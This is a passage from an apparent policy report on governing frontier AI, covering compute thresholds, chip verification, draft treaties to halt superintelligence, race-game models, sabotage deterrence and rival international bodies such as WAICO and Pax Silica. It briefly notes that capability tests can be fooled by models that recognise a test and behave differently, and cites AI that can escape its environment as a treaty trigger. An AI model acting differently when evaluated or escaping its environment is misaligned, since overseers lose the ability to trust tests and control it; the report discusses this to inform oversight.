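Developers can also improve a model without a large new training run. They can train a small model on a larger one's answers, adjust an existing model with little computation, or let it compute for longer before it replies. A count of the original training operations does not capture much of this improvement.

### Can the rules keep up?

The parties could lower the limit on a schedule. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips and monitoring known data centres would still work, because inspectors would follow each chip wherever it was. The search for hidden chips would fail first. A million missing chips could fill at most ten sites of 100,000, but more than 350 sites of 2,800. These figures are upper bounds, since the missing chips probably belong to many different owners, but they show why a registry should start years before any limit gets strict,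 so that inspectors have fewer unregistered chips to look for later.

Lower limits would also subject more developers to inspection, most of them harmless. One draft treaty would set its limit as low as 10^24 operations. Some experts instead want to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26, because frontier developers now use far more computing than they did when lawmakers chose the threshold.

Capability tests would not need adjusting in this way, because they measure what a model can do, however little compute its developer used to train it. The American testing institute has agreed to study ways of running them while keeping models, data and test questions confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. Such methods would ease the secrecy problem but would not help with undeclared models or with models that recognise a test and behave differently.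 Inspectors would also need proof that the model they tested is the one the company runs. A treaty could therefore use capability tests instead of a compute limit, but checking compliance would still require the same records and devices.

Governments could also check how companies use their models. A laboratory may run thousands of copies of a new model in its own research long before releasing it. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* suggests verifying that the model running on a set of chips, for example for internal AI research, has passed agreed tests. Running that many copies takes a lot of hardware, so such checks could remain useful even after training runs become too small to detect. They too would weaken with time. According to figures Gomes cites, the price of using a model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold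 a year, depending on the task. Ansari found almost no research on monitoring models in use.

A more drastic option is to restrict the research that makes training cheaper. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how to check compliance with such restrictions and warns that others could misuse the checks or learn from this work how to evade them. Such a rule would probably be harder to verify than a compute limit, because research needs far less equipment than a frontier training run and forbidden research would be hard to distinguish from ordinary computer science.

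### Trials so far

The closest projects to a pilot are small. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a trial system that records the network traffic of one rack of Nvidia chips and repeats some of the computations to check them. Amodo also hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed on several racks, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its results, including failures. These descriptions come from Amodo, which has a commercial interest in the field, but at this stage the technology most needs independent teams trying to defeat it.

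No government has reported letting a rival test such equipment in a working frontier data centre, so a verified limit on training is still only a proposal. But Chinese and Western researchers are working on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) concludes that the methods differ in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research and testing, as well as talks with governments and industry.

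Nuclear testing offers a precedent for such a trial. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty did not take effect for 16 years, largely because the US government doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site with their own instruments. The two governments agreed on detailed verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December. Amodo cites the experiment as an inspiration for verifying AI agreements. American and Chinese engineers could begin with one rack of older chips and a model whose weights are already public, which would let them test each other's devices without revealing secrets.

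## Draft treaties to cap or halt the most capable AI

Several groups have drafted treaties that would use chip counts and inspections to stop or delay the most capable AI. The drafters start from the fact that no developer can show in advance that a system far more capable than people would stay under human control. With most risky technologies, people build first and then correct what goes wrong. The drafters think this would fail with superintelligence because the first serious failure might leave nobody able to correct it, so they want proof of safety before anyone builds such a system.

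### The public calls

In a March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause for six months and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

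Later appeals went to governments. In September 2025 Maria Ressa presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. In it, more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, and to enforce the agreement robustly. They left the choice of red lines to governments. As of December 2026, governments have not reached such an agreement.

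The statement on superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe and the public strongly supports it. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon. The statement is only a sentence or two long and does not specify who would enforce the ban.

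In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the leading AI laboratory Anthropic, argued for a global slowdown, which he wrote "will require cooperation with China", according to Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*. In the same essay he called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Beijing had some reason to object, since a slowdown on these terms would have kept the United States ahead.

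Amodei later made a simpler offer, saying "we should do it" if a pause was global and verifiable and included China. He still opposed a pause by American companies alone, and thought the chances of a global one were very low, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). On 8 December a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether it agreed with slowing AI in this way. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, neither accepted nor rejected a pause, replying that China supported in-depth exchanges and practical cooperation on AI safety at the UN and in other multilateral forums, according to Yicai's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* (2026).

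### Three drafts

The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. It has 15 articles, each with a commentary. *A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, is a phased policy plan that begins with national laws and moves on to a treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends provisions for a "conditional" treaty, which would pause a model's development only if testers found the risk unacceptable.

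| | MIRI draft | *A Narrow Path* | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a halt | A training run above a fixed size, or banned research | Work towards superintelligence, including AI that improves other AI or can escape its environment | Testers find that a model poses an unacceptable risk |
| Duration | Unlimited, with a review every three years | 20 years | Until the risk is acceptable |
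| Training thresholds | Approval needed above 10^22 operations; ban above 10^24 | Licences, and limits on how general a system's abilities may be | One threshold, which AI safety institutes would set and revise |
| Chip clusters | Anything larger than 16 H100s goes into a monitored site | Licences for large data centres | No cap; cloud companies identify and report large customers |
| Inspecting body | A new technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | National regulators, then an international commission | A network of AI safety institutes |

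MIRI's draft would let developers train models freely with up to 10^22 operations. Above that, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and data and use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing at the site. Training above 10^24 operations would be illegal. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models but could train them further with no more than 10^23 operations.

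The limit on chip clusters fits these thresholds. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 useful operations per second under favourable conditions. To reach the level that needs approval, they would take:

*10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 625,000 seconds, or about a week*

Reaching the banned level would take a hundred times as long, or about two years. A small hidden cluster could therefore break the approval rule fairly easily, but not the ban.

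Better algorithms would weaken these limits. If they cut the computation needed threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then in five years the same 16 chips could take just three days, without approval, to match what a 10^24 run achieves today. MIRI's draft therefore also bans the design of better AI chips and research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

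Scholefield and colleagues found proposals to start regulating at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range that suggests how little anyone knows about where the danger begins. Their own draft treaty leaves the AI safety institutes to set the figure.

Under the conditional treaty, the institutes would test every model above the threshold, including military models, at intervals during its development. Unless the institutes were convinced that the risk was acceptable, governments would have to make the developer pause. But testing cannot currently prove that a model is safe, as Britain's institute has acknowledged. If the institutes insisted on proof, the treaty would become a ban in practice. If they approved every model that passed their tests, they might approve a dangerous one.

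Researchers disagree about what evidence should be required and who should provide it. Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, wanted tests that would persuade a sceptical politician, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil wanted developers to provide positive evidence of safety, which is closer to what the public statements ask for and much harder to satisfy.

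### Penalties and exits

MIRI's draft would put the agreement under an Executive Council that initially has two members, the United States and China. The council decides by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. This makes both governments more likely to accept the draft, but it weakens enforcement where it matters most, because inspecting a suspected site requires consensus. The United States could block an inspection in Nevada, and China could block one in Xinjiang. Each country would also receive all the technical body's data and use its own intelligence services, which partly addresses the problem. *Article IV*, another version of the article on training, from If Anyone Builds It, would let the council grant exemptions by a two-thirds majority. That rule makes little sense for a council of two, since both members would still have to agree.

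Penalties start with extra monitoring, the loss of chips and calls for sanctions. As a last resort, Article XII allows a party with credible evidence of a violation to sabotage a rival's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The action must be proportionate and end when the threat does, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep this promise after a strike on its own territory.

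States outside the agreement could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and would face the same threat of force if they tried to build superintelligence. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment during that time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and does not make a departing state give up its reactors. The stricter rule makes sense because without it a country could build up its chips under the agreement and then leave. But the United States would have to accept that it could never leave with its AI industry intact, and few senators would vote for that.

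The other two texts give less detail on withdrawal. Scholefield and colleagues instead discuss incentives, such as sharing the benefits of AI with members and restricting trade in AI products with countries that do not meet the standards.

### When restraint pays

A simple game shows why a government might sign such a treaty and then cheat. Countries A and B each choose whether to hold back or race. The numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is for each country, with A's result first.

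| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. A promise alone does not remove the incentive to race.

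Inspections can. Suppose a cheat who is caught early loses the advantage, because the other country starts racing too, and also pays a penalty *F*. If the chance of being caught is *p*, cheating is worth on average:

*5 × (1 − p) + (1 − F) × p*

Holding back is worth 3, so it is at least as good as cheating when *p* is at least 2 ÷ (4 + *F*).

| Chance of being caught | Value of cheating, no penalty | Value of cheating, penalty of 4 |
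|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| 25% | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 2.0 | −1.0 |

Inspectors need to catch at least half of all cheats if there is no penalty, but only a quarter if the penalty is 4. A heavy penalty can make up for weak inspections, but only if the cheat expects it to be imposed. Inspectors also have to detect the cheating before the cheat's lead is too large to close.

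Fear of disaster also changes the game. Suppose that if either country races, there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that lowers each country's payoff by 40. The expected loss is then 4 for each country unless both hold back. Racing alone is now worth 1, less than the 3 from holding back together, so neither country wants to cheat if it trusts the other to hold back. But if A expects B to race, A still does better by racing (−3) than by holding back (−4). Mutual racing and mutual restraint are therefore both stable, and which one the countries reach depends on what each expects of the other. Inspections would then mainly serve to reassure each country that the other is holding back, and modest ones might be enough.

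This explains why the drafters spend so much effort on persuading governments that the danger is real, and why persuading one government is not enough. If US leaders feared superintelligence but thought China's leaders did not, they would still have a reason to race to build it.

### What the race model adds

The game has only two choices, but real laboratories can also race more or less carefully. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The fastest team wins, and the care it took is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team dislikes a rival's safe victory, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

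When two teams know each other's skill, the leader takes as much care as it can without letting the other team profit by overtaking it:

*leader's safety = lead in skill ÷ enmity* (up to a maximum of 1)

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent. Better relations reduce the risk even without a signed agreement, and a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader.

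More teams can also make the race more dangerous. Surprisingly, the risk also grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities. A team that does not know how close its rival is has less reason to cut corners at the last moment. A conditional treaty that let rivals see each other's test results while both kept developing might therefore speed up the race. MIRI's draft would let the technical body share summaries of results but not the AI models themselves. The model of the race leaves out binding agreements, however, and inspectors could confirm that a country had stopped without revealing how capable its best system was.

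### Sabotage as a substitute for a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that rival states hold each other back through deterrence, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They doubted that rivals needed a treaty to do this. If one state tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would spy on the project, then disrupt its training runs with cyberattacks and, if necessary, attack its data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. They thought states were already in this situation, and wanted governments to make it more stable by agreeing on how attacks would escalate and by building data centres away from cities.

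In the game above, sabotage is a penalty that no court or council has to impose. Critics, including analysts at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, doubted that it would be reliable. Unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, a training run that leads to superintelligence may look much like any other, so a government might attack too late or over a false alarm. The target could spread its work over many sites or keep copies of its models. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre could also start a war between nuclear powers, which makes the threat less believable.

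MIRI's draft treaty relies on the same threat as MAIM but addresses the problem of timing. A published limit gives governments something definite to watch for, such as an undeclared cluster or a training run above 10^24 operations. This improves on MAIM, although a strike could still escalate under either proposal.

### Is the price too high?

A ban would give up benefits as well as reduce risks. If governments had adopted MIRI's limits in November 2025, developers could not have trained the frontier models of 2026. Scher and colleagues accept this loss but would keep existing models in use and allow exemptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars. They also point to a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed humans at every task. Someone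 who shares that estimate can accept a large economic loss to avoid the risk, but someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand will find the ban far out of proportion.

The power the draft would give governments is a more awkward issue for its drafters. A state that knows where every large cluster is and what AI researchers are working on could abuse that knowledge. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, control of superintelligence might fall to between one and ten people at a private company. That is a fair point about companies, but it does not address the power the draft gives to the United States and China, which could amend the agreement for every member without the others' consent. Countries that already complain of being left out of AI governance would have good reason not to join.

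Many people also doubt that anyone could enforce a ban. Ansari found that the checks a treaty most needs are the least mature. Scher and colleagues set their limit at 16 chips, but they themselves expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They rely on other evidence to fill the gap, since few people can do the forbidden research and any of them might report it. That may work against a large secret project in a country that whistleblowers can leave, but it is much less convincing for a small team with a new method and ordinary computers.

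Critics also say that it is too early to set limits, and that governments should wait until tests show real danger. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and that waiting makes control harder because once a dangerous model exists, governments must police its use as well as the training of new models.

Events since then support this answer but also weaken their draft. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to do much themselves to advance the creation of superintelligence. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, so a treaty that freezes training but leaves companies free to run their current models would have a large gap. The drafters would need to add the controls on use that they hoped to avoid.

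### From draft to negotiation

No government has tabled any of these texts or a similar one of its own, so all three remain proposals. The leaders who called for control of frontier models in September 2026 asked states to explore an institution but did not ask them to accept a cap. The News International reports that Trump has rejected calls for a pause because it would give China an edge.

Scher and colleagues did not expect quick agreement and described a possible path in stages. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems each year and tell each other before large training runs. Limits would come only after that. The incident channel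 that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September belongs to the second stage. They could also use it to give advance notice of large training runs, which would not require either country to stop anything.

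## Joint laboratories, shared access and rival country groups

A treaty that only forbids things gives a government little reason to join unless it already fears the dangers of AI. Other proposals offer members a share in AI research or its benefits. If several countries jointly own a laboratory and all get its results, each has less to fear from falling behind and so less reason to race.

In the invented game between countries A and B, sharing half the gain from racing alone would be enough to remove the reason to race. Racing alone was worth 5 and left the other country with nothing, while each got 3 if both held back and 1 if both raced. If a country that raced alone had to give half its gain to the other, it would keep 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by holding back. The other country would also get 2.5, more than the 1 it would get by joining the race. Each country would therefore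 do better by holding back, whatever it expected the other to do.

The weak point is that a country with a commanding lead in AI could refuse to hand over what it owes. A joint laboratory would make refusal harder because no member would hold the system alone, although the host country could still seize the building.

### CERN as a model

Twelve European states founded CERN near Geneva in 1954, and it now has 25 members. Each member has one vote on the governing council, however much it pays. Contributions depend on national income, so Germany covers about a fifth of the roughly 1.2 billion Swiss francs that members pay each year. Members' scientists can use machines that no single member would have built. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public.

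CERN's members lose very little by sharing their results, because nobody gains a military or commercial advantage by finding a new particle first. A laboratory for advanced AI would produce files that people could steal, sell or use in weapons. CERN also works slowly. Its council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the first beam went round it in 2008. Neither the United States nor China is a member, and CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine, even though its research is not military.

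ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, is a closer political match because the United States, China, Russia and the EU are all members, but its delays make it a worse match for speed. They signed the agreement in 2006 and hoped to switch the reactor on about ten years later, but its managers now expect research to begin in 2034.

### Three designs for AI

The safety project that Ho and colleagues proposed in 2023 is closest to CERN, since governments would pay for research and every company could carry on as before. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a consortium that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do most of what people can. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed that countries accept safety rules in return for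 chips and other benefits, without a joint laboratory.

| | Safety project | MAGIC | Chips for Peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | States willing to fund it | The United States, China and an initial coalition, then any country | The United States and its democratic allies, then most states that accept the rules |
| Control | A joint research programme; companies keep their own models | One laboratory with a monopoly above a compute threshold | Members agree on standards and apply them in their own law |
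| Security | Must be good enough for companies to lend their models | No internet connection, vetted and monitored staff, a neutral site | Protection of model weights; export controls on chips, cloud computing and risky models |
| Route to agreement | Governments pool research money | National moratoria first, then a treaty | Existing cooperation on export controls, made more formal |

### The case for a monopoly, and the fear of one

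MAGIC's researchers would begin with models at about the level of GPT-4 and try to match their abilities using designs they could prove safe. They would then increase those abilities slowly, stopping whenever they could not prove safety. The first products would be narrow scientific tools, such as ones for medicine, which the consortium could share with every member because an extra copy costs almost nothing.

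Everywhere else, training a model with more than 10^24 operations would be illegal. Members would require cloud companies to block larger runs, and would deny chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. In 2023 this threshold affected only a few companies. By mid-2025 developers had trained at least 50 models above it, so creating a monopoly would now require shutting down part of an existing industry.

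The safety argument for a single laboratory is that, without rivals, it would not have to rush. *Taking control* (2023), which also calls for MAGIC, argues that a worldwide cap on computing would free MAGIC's researchers from "a dangerous race to godlike AI". This is partly supported by the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which adding teams can make the race more dangerous. Governments would also have only one laboratory to monitor.

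The consortium would also give everyone reason to fear it, because whoever directed it would control the most powerful AI in existence and no competitor could check its claims. Hausenloy and colleagues describe the laboratory's cameras, patrols and background checks in far more detail than its governance. They do not settle how members would vote or what would happen if the host country refused to let the others in. They suggest Singapore as a host because it has good relations with both Washington and Beijing, but a small state could do little to stop either from taking over the laboratory.

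The MAGIC proposal's example of good security is the Manhattan Project, which the US military kept secret while employing about 130,000 people at its peak. It is a poor example, because Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on the bomb's design, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949. Unlike a bomb design, an AI model stolen from MAGIC could be used without building a factory.

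Hausenloy and colleagues admit several other drawbacks. One central laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many competing groups. Fewer than ten coordinated laboratories might do better, but would be harder to secure. A method for getting the same ability from a smaller model might look like safety research, but applying it to the largest models could make them much more capable. They do not examine whether governments would agree to any of this.

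The case for safer development therefore holds only if the members can control the laboratory, which is the least detailed part of the design. Belfield proposed a milder arrangement, in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models in a public-private partnership. He thought it could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one company or country. But it would exclude China, which would then have good reason to build its own.

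### Chips in exchange for rules

O'Keefe, a legal scholar who had worked at OpenAI, named his proposal after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI and stop outsiders from undercutting them. Sharing the benefits would give countries a reason to accept the other two commitments, much as access to reactors did under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Poorer members could choose among cheap access to models, computing power to run them, help training their own experts, and cash.

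The United States and its democratic allies have leverage because they contribute more than 90 percent of the value of AI chip production. A central organisation would check each member's regulation through inspections and peer reviews. A country that broke the rules could lose its access to advanced chips and models.

O'Keefe saw that a country could collect chips and model weights and then leave. Remote access would be safer because the supplier can cut it off, but that also makes it less useful to the country that depends on it. He also thought the plan would work best if private companies led AI development and governments regulated them in good faith. A government that builds frontier models itself, or regards a company as a national champion, is a much less reliable inspector.

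The United States briefly had a rule with some of the same mechanisms. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it sorted countries into three groups for access to advanced chips: close allies, which faced almost no restrictions; countries under arms embargoes, such as China and Russia; and a large middle group. Membership of the top group depended on being an ally rather than on regulating AI well. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it. The safety bargain in Chips for Peace, MAGIC and an international safety laboratory are all still only proposals.

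### Europe's version of CERN

In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen promised a European council for AI research that would pool resources as CERN does. The following February the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for companies and scientists. It called the partnership "akin to a CERN for AI", although computing centres do not by themselves make anyone work together.

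The research side became RAISE, a virtual institute that links existing European laboratories. It started as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, roughly 40 times as much. CERN's members pay more than ten times the pilot's budget every year. RAISE is operating and can support some safety work, one of its many subjects, but it is too small to keep up with a frontier developer or give companies a reason to stop racing.

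### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and 12 Asian countries. Eight more countries signed two weeks later: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November, 38 countries had signed, according to Yicai.

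WAICO is independent of the UN, though its members promise to follow the purposes of the UN Charter. They want AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main tasks as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. China has also offered 5,000 training places to developing countries, as Tsinghua University's CISS noted.

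The agreement creates only two bodies, a Council and a Secretariat, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. The Council needs two-thirds of the members present to make a decision. It decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of those present and voting. If all 38 signatories became members, 26 would make a quorum and 18 of them could pass a decision. China would have no veto under these rules, though as founder and host it will have plenty of informal influence.

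WAICO's aims include safety, but it has no inspectors, testing body or power to restrict a model. A proposal on the Völkerrechtsblog, an international law site, would have given a body of the same name authority to harmonise safety standards. A commentary in China Daily compared China's plan to CERN, but WAICO has no laboratory or shared research programme.

Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption, ratifies agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first country to ratify the agreement, on 6 November. WAICO has therefore been agreed but is not yet operating. In the policy dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarised, participants called it more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They also said that few African countries had joined, but more than a third of the first 37 signatories are African. They had better grounds for saying that China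 has so far helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

China's most relevant offer on safety came from outside WAICO. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state academy behind the July 2026 invitation to pool evaluation methods, also wants organisations to share benchmarking resources, according to Tanner and colleagues. WAICO could provide members and trained staff for this work. Whether the work would improve safety depends on what the tests measure, since a benchmark of how well a model translates or codes reveals little about whether people can control it.

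### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Partnership

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. It is based on a non-binding declaration. Tanner and colleagues report that ten partners joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The ten were the EU, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

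At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which supports a pro-growth approach to AI. In November, the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*. None of these arrangements is known to require members to test models.

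Supporters of Pax Silica consider its membership alone a diplomatic achievement. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) points out that Israel and Qatar joined within 48 hours of each other. Several participants in the dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarised were less impressed, because Pax Silica has no public roadmap and little money. The State Department expects to award three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million, using funds originally meant for semiconductor security.

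One of its projects could help AI safety, although that is not its purpose. The State Department wants a platform that records where chips, AI equipment and minerals come from so that customs officers can clear them faster, starting with a trial in Panama. The platform would provide part of the record that a chip registry needs, but it would not show where a chip ends up or what it computes. China would be unlikely to trust a registry run by a US-led supply-chain group, so a neutral body would have to hold or check the data.

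### Could either group support common safety rules?

WAICO and Pax Silica compete for members, standards and markets, but nothing in their published documents stops a country from joining both or from accepting safety rules made elsewhere. Kazakhstan has done all three. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI. The country had joined Pax Silica three weeks earlier, and in September it signed the leaders' call for mandatory testing of frontier models, as did Germany and the Netherlands, which belong to Pax Silica but not WAICO.

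The danger is more a habit of treating every technical question as a choice between Washington and Beijing than a direct conflict of rules. Several participants in the dialogue thought the two groups together could reinforce that habit. The participants also thought the United States and China might split over standards for agents. If WAICO's members adopted one method for testing agents and America's partners another, developers could choose the easier test, and governments would struggle to compare results.

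Many Pax Silica signatories also want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models, after Washington restricted Anthropic's models in June. Some companies have turned to Chinese models because they are cheaper or easier to get, while others use both American and Chinese models. This weakens any plan to trade access for safety rules. A government will not accept burdensome inspections in return for a model that the supplier may withdraw at short notice, especially if a rival supplier requires none.

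Well over 100 UN members had joined neither group by the latest published counts, even counting every EU country as part of Pax Silica. Governments put capacity-building first in the UN consultation of 2026, so many will probably lean towards whichever group provides it, and neither group has made safety testing a condition.
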